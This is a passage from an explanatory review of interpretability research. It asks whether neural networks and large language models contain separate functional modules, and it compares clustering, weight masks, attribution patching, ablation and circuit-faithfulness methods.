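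Lange and colleagues expected all eight measures to produce similar groupings, but the groupings differed. The researchers always compared groupings of the same layer in the same network, so the differences can only come from the choice of measure. Training only slightly reduced the disagreement between upstream and downstream groupings.

Ablation is a downstream test because it measures what happens to the output. Clustering neurons by their activity and then removing the clusters therefore combines two criteria that may not agree. Even if no cluster is selective, the network may still contain modules that a downstream measure would find. Lange and colleagues did not ablate their clusters, so it is still untested whether downstream groupings would do better than those of Hod and colleagues.

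Their other finding, that dropout makes neurons into near-copies of each other, affects how to interpret a lesion test. Suppose a layer of 12 neurons performs four functions, with three copies of a neuron for each. Removing a cluster of three copies abolishes one function. Three random neurons all belong to the same function in only 4 of the 220 possible draws, so removing a random group almost always leaves at least one working copy for every function. Removing a cluster will therefore do much more damage than removing a random group. The clusters are necessary and selective, but each contains one neuron's computation repeated three times. This is a much weaker kind of module than a group whose members do different parts of a job.

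### A weight mask for each function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions again but worked with weights instead of neurons. They kept the trained weights fixed and learned a mask that either keeps each weight or sets it to 0. They trained each mask so that the network would perform one chosen function well with few weights. The remaining weights are the part of the network that performs that function. Comparing masks shows whether different functions use different weights, and whether the network uses the same weights each time it performs the same function.

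The second question arises, for example, when a network has to add two separate pairs of numbers. It could learn addition once and use the same weights for both pairs, or it could learn addition twice. Csordás and colleagues found that common networks often fail to reuse their parts.

An experimenter using ablation can easily mistake such duplication for specialisation. Removing the weights for the first pair would leave the second pair intact, and the experimenter would report a selective group, although the network has two copies of one skill. In a translation model, a group that controls tense in main clauses but not in subordinate clauses might be the same kind of duplicate. A test for modules should therefore include a case where the same function appears in a different setting.

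This method trains a mask and keeps the weights fixed. Lin and colleagues instead found subnetworks for translation directions by fine-tuning the weights, which may have created some of the division they found. Fixed weights avoid that problem, but a mask that performs well shows only that some subset of the weights can carry out the function. The intact network may use other weights.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

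*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* is the largest test of separate functions in language models. It examines feed-forward neurons in models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers chose 46 tasks to match four networks in the human brain, for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. The language tasks cover English grammar, word forms and word categories, and none of the 46 tasks involves translation.

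Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have opposite answers. "The actresses" calls for *stand*, for example, and "The actress" calls for *stands*. The most reliable way to find the neurons responsible would be to run the first prompt once for every neuron, each time giving that neuron the value it has in the second prompt, and see how much the answer changes. Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.77 million feed-forward neurons, so this would take 1.77 million runs for each pair. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate:

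attribution = (value in the original prompt − value in the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the score of the right answer would change if the neuron's value rose very slightly. If a neuron is at 0.8 for *actresses* and 0.2 for *actress*, and the gradient is 0.5, its attribution is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.3. A neuron that distinguishes singular from plural but doesn't influence the verb has an attribution near 0 because its gradient is near 0. One that influences the verb but has the same value in both prompts has an attribution of 0 because the difference is 0. Scoring every neuron takes two runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together.

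This is an approximation because it assumes that the effect of a small change scales up to a large one. If the network already strongly prefers *stand*, a slight change may make no difference and the gradient will be close to 0, even though changing the neuron all the way to its other value might flip the verb. Redundant neurons can cause the same error. The researchers therefore treated the attributions as predictions and tested them with ablation.

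They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and tested the model on a different task after replacing those neurons' values with values from the second task's alternative prompts. Testing on a different task matters because removing the neurons with the highest attribution for a task is bound to harm that task. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. The table gives the drop for each domain in percentage points.

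| Domain | Number of tasks | Own neurons changed, tested on other tasks in the domain | Own neurons changed, tested on other domains | Other domains' neurons changed, tested on this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The difference was not statistically significant in either direction for social reasoning, but it was significant in both directions for the others, and all six models showed the overall pattern. The researchers also clustered the tasks, though not the neurons, by how many top neurons the tasks share. Without domain labels, the algorithm nearly reproduced the domains, with an agreement of 0.78 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their wording gave at most 0.39. GPT-2, which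 could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, did not show the separation among the three kinds of reasoning. These controls make it unlikely that the groups merely reflect the vocabulary of the prompts.

The size of the damage depends heavily on what replaces the neurons' values. The researchers repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with three kinds of replacement. These are the drops on other tasks in the same domain:

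| Domain | Value from the alternative prompt | Average value | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Using the value from the alternative prompt does the most damage because that value is evidence for the wrong answer. The researchers describe it as actively misleading. Mean replacement and zeroing come closer to testing whether the model needs the neurons. Each lowers scores by between 1.5 and 8.5 points, and by less than 1 point in the other domains. So the neurons are specialised, but the model keeps most of each ability without them. The study compared them only with neurons for other tasks and does not report a test with random neurons.

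### Can damage identify a module?

A year earlier, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, had objected to this reasoning in studies from 2024, in which researchers zeroed parts of a model and concluded from the damage that they had found a language network. In one of these studies, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons whose activations differ most between sentences and lists of non-words.

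The objection has two parts. First, the damage may come from neurons like C in the first section's example. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so their differences will also tend to be large and the selection will favour them. Even storing such values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Second, removing a fraction of what an ability depends on can break it, and the experiment doesn't show how large the rest is.

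*Modular Cognitive Architecture* supports a good reply to the first part. Its main ablation sets neurons to values they take on real prompts, and it cites Hanna and colleagues for this choice. A neuron with a huge but constant value gets an attribution of 0 because its value is the same on both prompts. The selectivity is the strongest point, because ablating neurons that the whole model relies on would have harmed all four domains, but the damage outside a group's own domain stayed below 5 points.

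Attribution patching leaves out neurons whose activations are the same for both prompts of a pair, whether they are outliers or do something useful for many tasks. Suppose a group of neurons detects that a prompt is a question and prepares the model to answer it. Because the group behaves the same way for both prompts, it never appears among the top neurons for any task, though every task may depend on it. Replacing its values with those from the alternative prompt would also change nothing. The selection and the main ablation therefore cover only the neurons that distinguish one answer from another, which is probably where tasks differ most.

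The effect becomes less specific to the domain as the group of neurons grows. In Qwen2.5-32B, changing the top 0.1% of neurons lowered accuracy by 18.3 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, a ratio of about 9. Changing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6. The most important neurons are therefore much more specialised than the next most important.

Hanna and colleagues chose their groups by a different rule, which sets no fixed size. They looked for a circuit, a part of the model that performs the task by itself when everything outside it receives values from a prompt with a different answer. They measured this by

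faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the altered prompt) / (intact model's score − score on the altered prompt)

and added components until the circuit reached 85%. They did this for five language tasks and five reasoning or knowledge tasks, in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Circuits made of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers needed up to 3% of all connections on average, depending on the task. Circuits made of whole heads and layers needed about a quarter of the model, and circuits made of single neurons (here the entries of each component's output) were closer to that size. A group of 0.1% is very small by comparison.

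With complete circuits, the boundary between language and other abilities was much less clear. The median overlap between two connection circuits was 0.15 for two language tasks, 0.11 for two other tasks and 0.11 for a language task and another task. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer. But the division reappeared when the researchers ran the circuit for one task on another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between language tasks and 0.14 between the others, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the boundary, depending on the direction. The separation was clearer for circuits made of neurons. All of these faithfulness values are low, so a circuit for one grammar task is far from sufficient for another.

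The comparison with the 46 tasks is inexact because the models were smaller, had no instruction tuning, and did fewer tasks. Hanna and colleagues also found their circuits by contrasting pairs of prompts, so their method, too, can miss constant shared machinery. Still, the two studies disagree less about the facts than about what to count. The models look modular if one counts only the few neurons with the greatest influence. Counting everything needed to reach 85% of normal performance instead gives circuits that overlap a little between tasks, with no single part for language.

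Ablation alone cannot show that a model has separate modules. Suppose a model translates verbs and nouns with the same 1,000 neurons, followed by 10 neurons that choose the verb's ending and 10 that choose the noun's. Removing the 10 verb neurons ruins verbs and spares nouns, and removing the 10 noun neurons does the reverse. Both groups are necessary and selective, which is the ideal result for an ablation experiment. Yet 99% of the neurons that translate verbs also translate nouns. The two small groups are specialised, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model translates verbs and nouns in separate modules.

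The missing test is to keep the 10 verb neurons and remove the other 1,010. Verb translation would fail, showing that the group is not sufficient. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after *an* passed this kind of test, but only within the layers that contain them.
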